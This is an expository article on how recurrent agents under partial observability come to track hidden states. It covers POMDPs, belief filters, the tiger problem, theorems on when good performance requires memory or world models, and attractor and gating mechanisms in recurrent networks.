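# How recurrent agents come to remember and model a partly hidden world, and how to study this during training

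## Partial observability, recurrent networks and what counts as a world model

An agent acts under partial observability when its current observation does not determine the state of its environment. For example, a robot in an office building may see a corridor that looks like several others, so what it should do next depends on how it got there. Recurrent neural networks, which carry a vector of activations from one time step to the next, can learn to use this history from rewards or prediction errors. Researchers who look inside the trained networks often find estimates of quantities the agent cannot see, as well as a record of earlier inputs. Some networks also encode how those hidden quantities change. Whether this counts as a "world model" depends on how the term is defined.

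### States, histories and beliefs

The standard formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by six components, (S, A, T, R, Ω, O). S is the set of environment states and A the set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward. These four make up an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the state. In a POMDP, the agent instead receives an observation from the set Ω, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a has led to s′. The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present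 state and action, so the past is useful only to an agent that does not know the present state.

An agent that maps each observation straight to an action does the same thing in every place that looks the same. Choosing at random helps a little, as Kaelbling and colleagues note, but effective behavior takes memory. What the agent has to work with is its history, the sequence of observations and actions so far:

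$$\eta_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

An agent's history grows without limit, so a practical agent needs a summary of it. A summary is a sufficient statistic if it loses nothing needed for the stated purpose. In an example from *Physical AI* (2026), an agent that only has to judge whether a drawer will open can forget the drawer's texture but must keep track of the possibility that it is latched. To answer new questions about the drawer's appearance, the agent could need much more detail.

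For the purpose of earning reward, the belief state is sufficient. It is the probability distribution over environment states given the history, b(s) = Pr(s | η). An agent that knows the POMDP can keep its belief current with the Bayes filter, which turns an old belief b, an action a and a new observation o into a new belief b′:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}.$$

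*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls the two steps of this calculation prediction and update. In the prediction step, the sum applies the transition probabilities to the old belief. In the update step, the factor O gives more weight to states that explain the observation well, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. The agent can then discard the observation.

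Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the filter with four squares in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. The agent starts out believing it is equally likely to be in any of the three non-goal squares. After it steps east and does not see the goal, its belief over the four squares is 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. A second step east, again without seeing the goal, gives 0.10, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent made the same observation twice, yet it is now fairly sure that it is in the fourth square. Keeping only the most probable square would discard how unsure the agent is, and a very unsure agent may do better to look for a landmark than to act on its best guess.

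### The listening task

The same paper contains a smaller example, the "tiger problem", which is simple enough to work through by hand. A tiger is behind one of two closed doors, and a reward is behind the other. The agent can open either door or listen. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1. When the agent listens, it hears the tiger behind the correct door with probability 0.85, and the tiger stays where it is. Opening either door resets the problem, with the tiger equally likely to be behind each door.

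Let b be the belief that the tiger is on the left. It starts at 0.5. After one left sound it is

$$b = \frac{0.85 \times 0.5}{0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5} = 0.85,$$

and after a second left sound

$$b = \frac{0.85 \times 0.85}{0.85 \times 0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.15} \approx 0.97.$$

If the second sound had been heard on the right, the belief would have returned to 0.5. Each left sound multiplies the odds on "left" by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and each right sound divides them by the same number. The belief therefore depends only on the number of left sounds minus the number of right sounds, not on their order.

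| Lead of left sounds over right | Belief in "left" | Probability that the next sound points left | Expected reward for opening the right door now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.745 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 0.829 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.846 | +9.4 |

Because the two probabilities add up to one, a single number describes the whole belief, and the optimal policy is a threshold on that number, as *Convex Is Back* (2025) explains. With one decision left, opening the right door beats listening when 10b − 100(1 − b) > −1, or b > 0.9. It takes two matching sounds to raise b that far. For play without a fixed end, Kaelbling and colleagues computed a policy that follows the same rule, with the agent listening until sounds from one side outnumber those from the other by two. If the sounds are right only 65% of the time, the agent has to wait for a difference of five, so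 noisier observations require more memory.

Belief states refer to hidden states, which the agent never observes. In *Predictive Representations of State* (2001), Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed summarizing the history with observable quantities alone. They used tests, which are sequences of actions and observations such as "listen, hear left; listen, hear left". The prediction for a test is the probability, given the history, that those observations occur if the agent takes those actions. A predictive state contains enough of these predictions to calculate all the others, and a few well-chosen tests can be enough. In the listening task, one test is enough. If the agent listens, the probability that the next sound points left is 0.15 + 0.7b. This probability determines b, which determines every other prediction.

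Littman and colleagues proved that an environment with a finite POMDP never needs more tests than its smallest POMDP has states, and sometimes needs fewer. In their float/reset example, the environment has five states in a line. One action drifts one step left or right at random. The other jumps to the right-hand end, and produces a 1 only if the system was already there. No fixed number of recent observations is enough to predict this system exactly, because the number of drifts since the last jump always matters, but two test predictions are enough. *Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2004) showed that some systems have a finite predictive state but no finite POMDP. So an agent can predict its environment perfectly without representing the hidden states a designer had in mind, and failing to find those states in a network does not show that it predicts poorly.

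### Recurrent networks and how training shapes them

A recurrent network updates its summary of the past by a learned rule,

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}),$$

where the vector h is the network's hidden state. (The environment's unseen quantities, such as the tiger's location, are better called hidden variables, to keep the two apart.) A further layer reads h and produces an action or a prediction. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, set this rule beside the Bayes filter and point out that the two have the same form: an old summary, the last action and the new observation go in, and a new summary comes out.

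The likeness shows only that a network could compute beliefs. In the listening task, it could do so with a running total, adding 1.73, the logarithm of 0.85/0.15, for each left sound and subtracting it for each right sound. The total is then the logarithm of the odds on "left". Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*. When the environment's transitions are deterministic, a linear recurrence with a suitable nonlinear encoding of the inputs reproduces the logarithm of the belief exactly, up to normalization. Listening meets that condition because the tiger stays put, but opening a door does not, and the network has to clear its total then.

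Training searches for such a rule, usually by backpropagation through time. This procedure treats each time step as one layer of a deep network, with the same weights in every layer. It passes the derivative of the output error backward through the hidden states, so that the weights can change in a way that would have preserved a useful early input. Each step back multiplies the derivative by another factor, and with standard activation functions these products shrink or grow exponentially. Schmidhuber (2015), in *On Learning to Think*, traces this problem to work in his laboratory in 1991. When the products shrink, an input that matters only much later may have almost no effect on the gradient, even if the network has enough capacity to store it. Long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent architecture, reduces the problem.

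Prediction training and reward training use different errors to update the weights. In prediction training, the target at every step is the next observation, and the update raises the probability the network gives to what actually came. After one left sound, the best forecast gives another left sound a probability of 0.745. A network that has forgotten the first sound can do no better than 0.5, so forgetting immediately makes its predictions worse.

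Reward training has no such target. Lambrechts and colleagues use Q-learning, in which the network outputs an estimate Q(η, a) of the discounted reward that will follow action a. After each step, training moves the estimate toward

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(\eta', a'),$$

the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Neither the tiger's location nor the next sound appears anywhere in this formula. The network gains from remembering a sound only because remembering improves its estimates of reward, and the large rewards arrive after the sounds that should have decided them. The agent's own choices also determine its data: one that never listens never receives an informative sound. And if the doors changed color in a predictable pattern that had no bearing on the tiger, prediction training would press the network to follow the pattern, while reward training would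 give it no reason to.

### Memory, state estimate and world model

Zhu calls the meaning of "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous", and other authors agree that the term has no settled definition. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, distinguishes understanding the present state of the world from predicting how it will change. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) defines a world model as a representation that recovers the latent variables behind the data. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, require a simple function from a network's activations to a simplified state of the world, and checks that the result is not trivial. They deliberately leave the effects of actions to later work. In the older, more demanding tradition that Singh and colleagues describe, a model must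 both track the state and generate the observations that would follow from a given series of actions.

In some systems the designer supplies the model as a separate part. Schmidhuber describes pairs of recurrent networks, dating back to 1990, in which one network acts and the other predicts its inputs. A single network trained to act has no such separate part, and people confuse three claims about what it contains. The weakest is that it has memory, meaning that its hidden state carries information about past inputs that is missing from the current observation. A stronger claim is that it estimates the present values of the hidden variables. The strongest is that it also has internal structure that encodes how those variables change when the agent acts. When the question is what an agent could do with its knowledge, only a network with this structure should be said to have a world model.

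Memory can exist without an estimate. Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, study a fading average of past observations,

$$z_t = \lambda z_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,y_t,$$

where y is the latest observation and λ sets how slowly the past fades. They prove that, under mild conditions, two different finite histories never give the same trace, so the trace preserves everything. Now apply it to the listening task with λ = 1/2 and a separate component for each kind of sound. The latest sound then outweighs all the earlier ones put together. After three left sounds and one right sound the belief in "left" is 0.97, yet the "right" component of the trace is the larger. An agent that acts on the larger component has kept the whole history and still behaves as if it had heard only the last sound. A sufficiently intricate decoder could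 recover the count, but Eberhard and colleagues show that histories which differ only in the distant past have traces that lie very close together, so such a decoder has to respond to tiny differences.

*Belief-State Engine* (2026) reports a loosely related failure in agents built on language models. On the same tiger problem, an agent that kept a running belief in ordinary words behaved exactly like one that kept no belief, over 40 paired runs. Keeping the belief as an explicit probability did let the agent accumulate evidence. The belief in that study was stored outside the network, so the result concerns whether an agent uses what it has written down and is little evidence about what a recurrent network learns.

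An agent can also estimate the hidden state without having knowledge general enough for new goals. Kaelbling and colleagues show that the optimal listening policy needs no explicit probabilities. It can run on a small graph that amounts to a counter with five positions, from a lead of two on the left to a lead of two on the right. Each position corresponds to a definite belief, so the counter does estimate where the tiger is. But if the penalty rises from 100 to 1,000, the threshold for opening a door with one decision left rises from 0.9 to about 0.99. Reaching that threshold takes a lead of three, which the counter cannot represent. It would alias leads of two and three, giving the same internal state to histories that now require different actions.

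A longer counter would fix that but still fail on a different type of goal. Suppose the agent is rewarded only if the tiger is behind the left door when play stops, and opening a door no longer brings any reward or penalty of its own. A good plan is to listen, open a door if the tiger seems to be on the right, and listen again, because opening a door gives the tiger an even chance of landing on the left. The counter does reflect the effects of these actions in a way, since it keeps its total while the agent listens and returns to zero after a door opens. Any estimator that stays accurate in a changing environment has to build in the effects of the actions it meets. But the counter applies these effects only after an action has happened, so the agent can't use it to compare, before acting, where the tiger would probably be after listening and after opening a door. An agent with a usable form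 of T could make that comparison for this goal or any other.

Good play alone does not show which of these an agent has. Li and colleagues point out that a lookup table could predict the next board in tic-tac-toe perfectly without containing anything we would call a model of the game. Researchers therefore measure both the agent's behavior and what happens inside its network. Regret is how far an agent's performance falls short of the best achievable, and in suitable tasks low regret is possible only with memory. A probe is a small model, often linear, trained to read a chosen variable from a network's activations, though it may pick up information that the network never uses. An intervention deliberately changes an internal activation to test whether behavior changes as predicted. In the listening task, an experimenter could probe the hidden state for b, then take an agent that has heard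 two right sounds, replace its hidden state with the one that follows two left sounds, and see whether it now opens the door on the right. Repeating both tests on successive checkpoints, which are copies of the network's weights saved during training, would show when the estimate first appears and when the agent begins to act on it.

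## Why good performance requires memory and predictions

The classical results on POMDPs show that an agent with an up-to-date belief state has everything it needs to act optimally, but they don't show that an agent must have one to act well. In the listening task, for example, the five-position counter plays optimally without storing any probabilities. To show that good performance *requires* some internal structure, we have to prove that every agent without it does worse. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, calls such results "selection theorems", a term from the researcher John Wentworth.

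The tasks strongly affect what a theorem of this kind can prove. An agent whose only task is to stay where it is needs no memory, and the best-known early argument has a problem because such agents meet its definition of success.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a system in state s and a regulator that responds with an action r, which together determine an outcome z = ψ(r, s). They counted the regulator as successful if the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by their entropy. Suppose that in state s the regulator sometimes picks an action leading to outcome z₁ and sometimes one leading to z₂. Shifting probability toward whichever outcome is already more common overall lowers the entropy, so this regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator must therefore produce a single outcome in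 each state. If several actions lead to that outcome, it can always take the same one. The simplest optimal regulator then acts as a function of the system's state, r = h(s), and Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

Conant and Ashby concluded that making a good regulator requires making a model, and that a brain that regulates well must contain one. They conceded that some equally successful regulators are not models, but called these "unnecessarily complex".

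The theorem requires very little of a "model". In the listening task, an agent that always listens receives −1 at every step, so its outcomes never vary and it is an optimal regulator by this standard. It listens whether the tiger is on the left or the right, so its action is a constant function of the tiger's location, which is enough to satisfy the theorem. The proof also gives the regulator direct access to the system's state, so it has nothing to infer or remember.

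Wentworth published a repair in 2021. His regulator sees only partial evidence X about the state, stores a summary M, and loses access to X. It then receives a second input, Y, which determines what game it is playing, and has to choose an action using only M and Y. Suppose the games are varied enough that whenever two pieces of evidence support different beliefs, the best actions differ in at least one game. Then an optimal regulator can't give them the same summary. If it also stores no more information than it needs, its summaries correspond one to one with the possible beliefs, so M is the belief state with different labels.

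In the listening task, let X be the sounds and Y the penalty for opening the tiger's door, and suppose the agent has one decision left. The best action is the same for leads of two and three sounds when the penalty is 100, but differs when it is 1,000. An agent that learns the penalty after the sounds have stopped therefore has to remember which of the two leads it heard. Wentworth's argument still assumes that the regulator is exactly optimal and uses the smallest possible summary, and a trained network is unlikely to meet either condition. The argument also replaces entropy with expected utility. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* keeps the entropy criterion and proves a version for a regulator with imperfect knowledge.

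Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, instead changed what it means to have a model. Their agent and environment are deterministic machines, in states x and y. An observer decides which joint states (x, y) count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set R of good joint states that the pair never leaves once it is inside. The observer can then interpret the agent, when it is in state x, as believing that the environment is in one of the states

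$$\psi(x) = \{\,y : (x,y)\in R\,\}.$$

Because the pair never leaves R, these attributed beliefs change consistently. When the agent acts, receives a sensor value and moves to a new state, its new belief includes every environment state that the old belief and the sensor value leave possible. The new belief may also include other environment states, which amounts to forgetting.

Suppose the sounds in the listening task are always right, and the agent only has to avoid opening the tiger's door. An agent that listens once, opens the door without the tiger and stops has a belief that begins as {left, right} and narrows to one side. The agent that listens forever is also a good regulator, but it has only one internal state, so its belief stays at {left, right}. Virgo and colleagues accept this consequence and give the example of a doorstop, which by their theorem has a trivial model of its surroundings.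 They also stress that the beliefs depend as much on the observer as on the agent, since a different choice of R gives different beliefs. Because their theorem covers every good regulator, it doesn't identify which tasks require an agent's internal state to track the world.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

A stronger conclusion requires the agent to succeed at more demanding tasks. Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that if an agent is competent at enough long goals, an outsider can work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. The theorem assumes a fully observed environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other.

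The proof uses an either-or goal. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a cup 70% of the time, and the robot can put the cup back and try again. It can meet its goal by turning left and then succeeding *at most* k times in ten attempts, or by turning right and then succeeding *more than* k times. The turn only shows which option the robot has chosen. The number of successes follows a binomial distribution, so the probability of at most six is 0.35 and the probability of at most seven is 0.62. The robot therefore has a better chance of meeting its goal if it turns right when k is 6 and left when k is 7. Someone who gives it this goal with every k from 0 to 10 sees the choice switch at 7, the median number of successes, and can infer that a grasp succeeds about 7 times in 10.

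For an imperfect agent the switch may come a little early or late. Let the agent's probability of reaching each goal be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable, for all goals with up to n subgoals in sequence. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, states the resulting error in the estimate of a transition probability P as

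$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For the gripper, with δ = 0.2 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.07, and making the goals four times as long halves this bound. Long goals are necessary because an agent can do well at one-step goals by knowing only which action is most likely to work. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can recover the probabilities from an agent that is good only at one-step goals.

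Cifuentes shows that for a deterministic agent, competence at far fewer goals is enough, rather than at every goal up to some length, and that these goals can be simpler. For example, one can ask the robot to choose between succeeding r times in a row, which has probability pʳ, and failing s times in a row, which has probability (1 − p)ˢ. An optimal robot prefers three straight successes (0.34) to one failure (0.30), but prefers one failure to four straight successes (0.24). Those two choices place p between 0.68 and 0.72. With questions of this form, the error falls roughly as log n / n, faster than in the original theorem.

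The method also seems to work on agents that break its assumptions. Richens and colleagues tried it in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the guarantee empty, yet the recovered probabilities were accurate on average and improved with goal length at about the predicted rate. A project at MATS, an AI safety research program, got a similar result in simulated control tasks with agents trained on only a handful of reward functions. In one task, Reacher, the agent moves a jointed arm. New policies trained entirely on the model implicit in a Reacher agent did nearly optimally on velocity goals, although the original agent had trained only on position goals.

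Nayebi explains part of this tolerance by proving a version that needs only low *average* regret and lets the agent choose at random. One part of the error then shrinks as the goals get longer, but another part, proportional to the average regret, does not.

The recovered model gives the probable effects of each action but not what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Nayebi's example has two actions and an unseen coin flip. The coin alone determines the next state in the first environment, while one of the actions reverses the coin's effect in the second. Both actions lead to each next state half the time in both environments, so transition probabilities can't distinguish the two. But after one action produces a result, the other action would have produced the same result in the first environment and the opposite result in the second.

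### Bets on future observations

This method fails under partial observability. The agent can't directly observe which state it is in, so its choices reflect a mixture of the transition probabilities of all the states it could be in. Environments with different hidden workings can also produce identical observations. Nayebi therefore asks the agent about future observations, using the tests that Littman and colleagues introduced for predictive states.

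Each test has a sequence of actions and a set W of possible results, where a result is the series of observations that follows. The agent bets on whether the result will fall in W. The environment then runs the actions regardless of the bet, and the agent succeeds if it bet correctly. Such a bet requires a prediction before any of the actions run, which the five-position counter could not make without additional mechanisms.

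Let p be the probability, given the history, that the result falls in W. The margin m = |p − ½| measures how far the bet is from a coin flip. The better bet wins with probability ½ + m and the worse one with probability ½ − m. An agent that makes the worse bet with probability w succeeds with probability

$$V = (1-w)\left(\tfrac12+m\right)+w\left(\tfrac12-m\right)=\tfrac12+m-2mw.$$

Nayebi defines regret as the fraction of the best achievable success that the agent misses, which gives

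$$\delta = 1-\frac{V}{\tfrac12+m} = w\cdot\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

A wrong bet adds more regret when the margin is larger, from none on a coin flip to almost the maximum on a near-certainty. Low regret therefore limits how often the agent can bet wrongly when the margin is large. For example, if the average regret is 0.02 and half the bets have a margin of at least 0.35, the agent chooses wrongly on that half less than 5% of the time on average.

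The choice of tests also matters. If the correct answer were nearly always "yes", an agent that always said "yes" would have low regret without having any information about the world, much like the agent that listens forever. Nayebi rules this out by requiring that both answers are sometimes clearly right.

### The cost of treating two histories alike

Nayebi's memory theorem concerns pairs of histories that end in the same observation, so that an agent can tell them apart only by remembering something. Let M be the agent's memory state, with its bets depending on the past only through M. Draw a pair of histories and a test at random. Let q be the probability that the agent aliases the pair, giving both histories the same M, and that the test also has p ≥ ½ + g after one history and p ≤ ½ − g after the other. The pair-regret, which is the average regret over the two histories and the tests,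 then satisfies

$$\text{pair-regret} \;\ge\; \frac{q\,c(g)}{2}, \qquad c(g)=\frac{4g}{1+2g}.$$

The proof is short. If two histories leave the agent in the same memory state, it bets "yes" with the same probability after both. "Yes" is the wrong bet after one history and "no" is the wrong bet after the other, so the two probabilities of betting wrongly add up to one. Each wrong bet loses at least c(g), because the margins are at least g. The average loss over the two histories is therefore at least c(g)/2, and such cases come up with probability q.

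In the listening task, take the histories right-right-left and left-left-left. Both end in a left sound. The belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.15 after the first and about 0.99 after the second. To turn this belief into a prediction about observations, let the agent see its reward, and let it bet on whether opening the left door would reveal the tiger. The smaller of the two margins is 0.35, so g = 0.35 and c(g) = 1.4/1.7 ≈ 0.82. If the agent aliases every pair and this is the only test, q is 1 and the pair-regret is at least 0.41. An aliasing agent has these options:

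| Bet after both histories | Regret after right-right-left | Regret after left-left-left | Pair-regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger on the left, as the last sound suggests | 0.82 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Either side, by coin flip | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Tiger on the right | 0 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Always betting on the last sound reaches the bound exactly, so no other strategy that uses only that sound can do better. An agent that keeps count has no regret. Choosing at random does not help, because the agent gets only one bet.

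The bound of 0.41 depends on the test and on how often the evaluation includes such cases. If the agent bets on the next sound instead, the probabilities of "left" are 0.255 and about 0.85, and the bound falls to 0.33 because noise in the sound blurs the difference between the two histories. If these cases make up 5% of the evaluation, the bound is only 0.02, and an agent with an average regret of 0.03 could be aliasing all of them.

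Nayebi extends the argument to different kinds of episodes. Suppose in some episodes the sounds come from the wrong side, so a left sound suggests the tiger is on the right. The best bet then flips, so an agent with low regret has to remember which kind of episode it is in. Nayebi compares persistent variables like this to functional primitives of emotion, but the proof only requires memory states to differ when the bets differ.

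### Why the size of a probability needs a different bet

An agent can have low regret on these bets without remembering everything that matters. Consider leads of two and three left sounds, which give beliefs of 0.970 and 0.995 that the tiger is on the left and call for different actions when the penalty is 1,000. The prediction for any test is a weighted average of its probabilities of success with the tiger on the left and on the right. Changing the belief by 0.025 therefore changes the prediction by at most 0.025. If the two histories' predictions fall on opposite sides of one half, they can't both be more than about 0.012 from it, so aliasing the histories need never add more than about 0.024 to the regret.

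Nayebi proves that the gap is general. The proof uses an environment that starts in one of two states that look identical. After the first step, whatever the agent does, the environment shows 0 forever with probability r and 1 forever otherwise. If r is greater than one half, the best bet on any test is "yes" if W includes the all-zeros sequence and "no" if it doesn't. This rule is the same whether r is 0.6 or 0.9, so we can't tell which environment an agent is in from its bets, even if it bets perfectly on every test. The bets show only whether each probability is above or below one half.

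To find out how large the probability is, one can vary what the agent gives up by betting. In a threshold bet, the agent chooses between betting that the result falls in W and taking a lottery ticket that wins with a known probability λ. An agent with no regret takes the bet when p is greater than λ. With ten tickets, at λ = 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, it takes the bet nine times if p is 0.9 and six times if p is 0.6. The fraction of times it takes the bet is an estimate of p. For K evenly spaced tickets and an average regret of δ̄, Nayebi proves that

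$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p-p)^2\big]\le 2\bar\delta+\frac{1}{4K^2}.$$

With a single ticket and no regret, the bound on the squared error is ¼, no better than a fair bet would give. With 100 tickets and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.005, small enough to tell a lead of two from a lead of three. But the guarantee weakens quickly for imperfect agents. An average regret of 0.02 allows a typical error of 0.2, and to guarantee a typical error of at most 0.012, the average regret must be below 0.0001. An agent may well do better than its guarantee, but using this theorem to show that a network tracks fine differences in belief requires an extremely good agent.

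Threshold bets can also reveal how the predictions change, which is the part of a world model missing from a state estimate. Nayebi considers environments where each action and observation changes a finite list of predictions by a fixed linear rule. The agent bets on each test in the list, and then on the same test with one more step in front, such as "listen, hear left, and then the test". If it does this after enough different histories, the answers determine the linear rules. So if an agent has low regret on all these longer bets, the rules for updating its predictions can be recovered from its choices, up to an error that depends on the regret and on how distinct the histories are.

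### When wandering can replace remembering

Two other extensions to partial observability start from the goals that Richens and colleagues used. Cifuentes proves that one can still recover the transition probabilities when the agent sees only observations and may act at random, as long as δ is less than one half. (If δ were larger, an agent could meet the standard by picking its first action with a coin flip, without revealing anything about those probabilities.) However, the result applies even when every state looks the same, so that the observations carry no information.

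This happens because Cifuentes states the goals in terms of the true states. In the gripper example, the robot would have to try to grasp the cup ten times, but it would not have to know when it was doing so. If it keeps choosing actions at random, it will eventually have made all ten attempts, and the cup will have behaved as it always does. There is no time limit, so acting at random is optimal after the robot's opening turn. The robot only needs to know which option is more likely, which requires the transition probability. Such an agent knows how the world changes but not what state the world is in, which is the reverse of the five-position counter.

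Cifuentes acknowledges that an agent can reach a goal about the hidden state without knowing it has done so, and that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. If the goals refer to observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world, for example when every state produces the same observation. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions could still be recovered when goals refer to observations. The theorem is sound, but it gives no reason to expect memory in an agent whose goals concern what it can observe.

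A three-state example from the same paper shows that randomness can substitute for memory. Two of the states look alike, and the third is the goal. To get from the first state to the goal, the agent must take a different action in each of the look-alike states. A deterministic agent without memory repeats the same action in both and never arrives, while an agent that chooses between the two actions at random arrives with probability one. The random agent needs four or more steps on average, but an agent that knows the environment and remembers having taken the first action needs only two. Memory is therefore useful here only if time matters. In Nayebi's bets, the agent can't try again, so it can't rely on repeated random attempts.

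Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, also use repeated attempts, but they study predictions of observations. Measuring how often an observation follows a given history requires producing that history many times, and under partial observability it may be impossible to return to it. They therefore assume that the environment resets between episodes, so that an experimenter can regenerate the history and probe the agent again. Under this assumption, they prove that an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must implicitly encode a predictive model of the observations.

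Regenerating an exact history can take a very long time. In the listening task, a particular sequence of eight left sounds and two right sounds comes up about once in 330 tries. The order of the sounds doesn't affect the belief, and the same sounds in any order come up about once in seven tries. Goyal and Yadav also accept histories whose belief states are close to the target, which adds a small, bounded error but reduces the number of samples exponentially. Resets are easy to arrange in a simulator, but much harder in a world where the agent's past actions have lasting effects.

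### What low regret leaves open

These results restrict which histories an agent can treat alike, or what an outsider can infer from its choices, but they don't determine how the agent stores what it knows. A network could store the difference between left and right sounds as a number, as the logarithm of the odds, or as a list of every sound it has heard. A lookup table with one entry for each history would work as well. Nayebi proves that two agents must have the same memory states, up to relabeling, if their regret vanishes on the same tests and neither keeps any distinction that the large-margin bets don't require. But the relabeling can be arbitrary, so a simple probe still might not be able to read the belief from the network's activations. An ordinary network can also store more than it needs.

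An agent also has no reason to keep distinctions that its tasks don't require. To play the listening task optimally, it has to decide when to open a door, but it doesn't have to bet on the next ten sounds or compare its chances with a lottery. If its training never includes such questions, the theorems about them don't apply to it, and it may answer them poorly even if it plays perfectly. The diversity of an agent's tasks therefore matters a great deal, and a claim that an agent "must" have a world model is incomplete unless it specifies the tasks and the level of regret.

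The theorems concern agents that already perform well, and they apply equally to a network trained by gradient descent and one written by hand. A network that bets on the last sound has a pair-regret of 0.41, while one that counts has a pair-regret of zero. The gradients a network receives during training determine whether it ever moves from the first rule to the second.

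## How a recurrent network stores the past and updates an estimate

The listening agent can keep its belief as a running total, the logarithm of the odds on "left", but the total must not change between sounds. A single linear unit can hold it. Let x be +1 for a left sound and −1 for a right sound, and let the unit follow

$$h_t = a\,h_{t-1} + 1.73\,x_t.$$

If the recurrent weight a is exactly 1, h is this total and the belief is b = 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ). To play optimally, an output layer only has to choose to open a door when h reaches 3.47 or −3.47, which happens when two more sounds have come from one side than from the other.

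### What keeps a memory in place

Training is unlikely to make a exactly 1. If a is less than 1, the contribution of each sound shrinks by that factor at every step. It halves in about 7 steps when a = 0.9 and in 69 steps when a = 0.99. If a is greater than 1, the contributions of early sounds grow until they outweigh those of later ones. In a network with many units, the state can change in many directions, each with its own factor. These factors are the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the update. Directions with eigenvalues just below 1 are slowly decaying modes, which hold a fading record of recent inputs.

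Noise limits even a perfect running total. If every step adds an error with standard deviation 0.1, the errors build up as a random walk, and after 300 steps the typical error is 1.73, as large as a whole sound. With a = 0.9 the error levels off at 0.23, but only because old errors decay as quickly as the memory of the sounds.

A nonlinear unit can avoid this by storing less. For example, the rule h′ = tanh(2h) has three fixed points, or states that the update leaves unchanged: 0 and about ±0.96. The one at 0 is unstable, but near ±0.96 each step shrinks a deviation to about 17% of its size. The unit can therefore correct small errors and hold one bit indefinitely, unless a disturbance carries the state past zero. But every positive value ends up at about 0.96, so the unit aliases leads of one, two and three. The five-position counter would need five stable fixed points.

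The exact log-odds can take many values, so storing them requires a continuous line of fixed points. In a large network, such a line can attract states from every side, and states on the line stay where they are. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023) describes such lines, rings and planes, which are called continuous attractors. The network corrects noise that pushes the state off the line, but noise along the line permanently changes the stored value. According to *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (2021), if N units have independent noise, only about √(1/N) of its size falls along a line. With 100 units that is a tenth, so the stored value still drifts, but slowly.

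An exact line attractor also requires precisely tuned weights. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) argues that training finds only an approximate continuous attractor, a surface on which the state moves very slowly. This may work just as well for a memory that has to last a few hundred steps. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) found approximate line attractors in networks trained to judge whether reviews were positive or negative, a task in which words add evidence much as sounds do for the listening agent.

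Gates let a network choose when to remember. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), each component follows a rule of the form

$$h_t = (1-z_t)\,h_{t-1} + z_t\,\tilde h_t,$$

where h̃ is a proposed new value and the network computes the gate z from its input and its previous state. A closed gate (z = 0) holds the old value, and an open one (z = 1) overwrites it. The listening agent could use an open gate to clear its total after opening a door. A closed gate also keeps out noise from the inputs, though it can't remove an error already in the stored value. If the gate closes only to 0.01, the memory halves in 69 steps. Gates make long memories easier to obtain, because a whole range of gate inputs gives z close to zero. *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs* (2020) showed that they gather many eigenvalues near 1, and *Theory of gating in recurrent neural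 networks* (2020) that they can produce an approximate running total without finely tuned weights.

A network can also store a memory in activity that keeps changing. A limit cycle is a closed orbit that attracts nearby states, and a network with several can store information by which one it follows. Pals, Macke and Barak (2024), in *Trained recurrent neural networks develop phase-locked limit cycles*, gave networks a reference oscillation and one of two brief stimuli. The network had to produce an oscillation in step with the reference after one stimulus and opposite to it after the other. In the solution they analyzed, each stimulus left the network on a different stable cycle. A strong enough stimulus made the other stimulus's cycle unstable, so the network left it. When the stimulus ended, both cycles were stable again, and the network stayed on the one it had reached.

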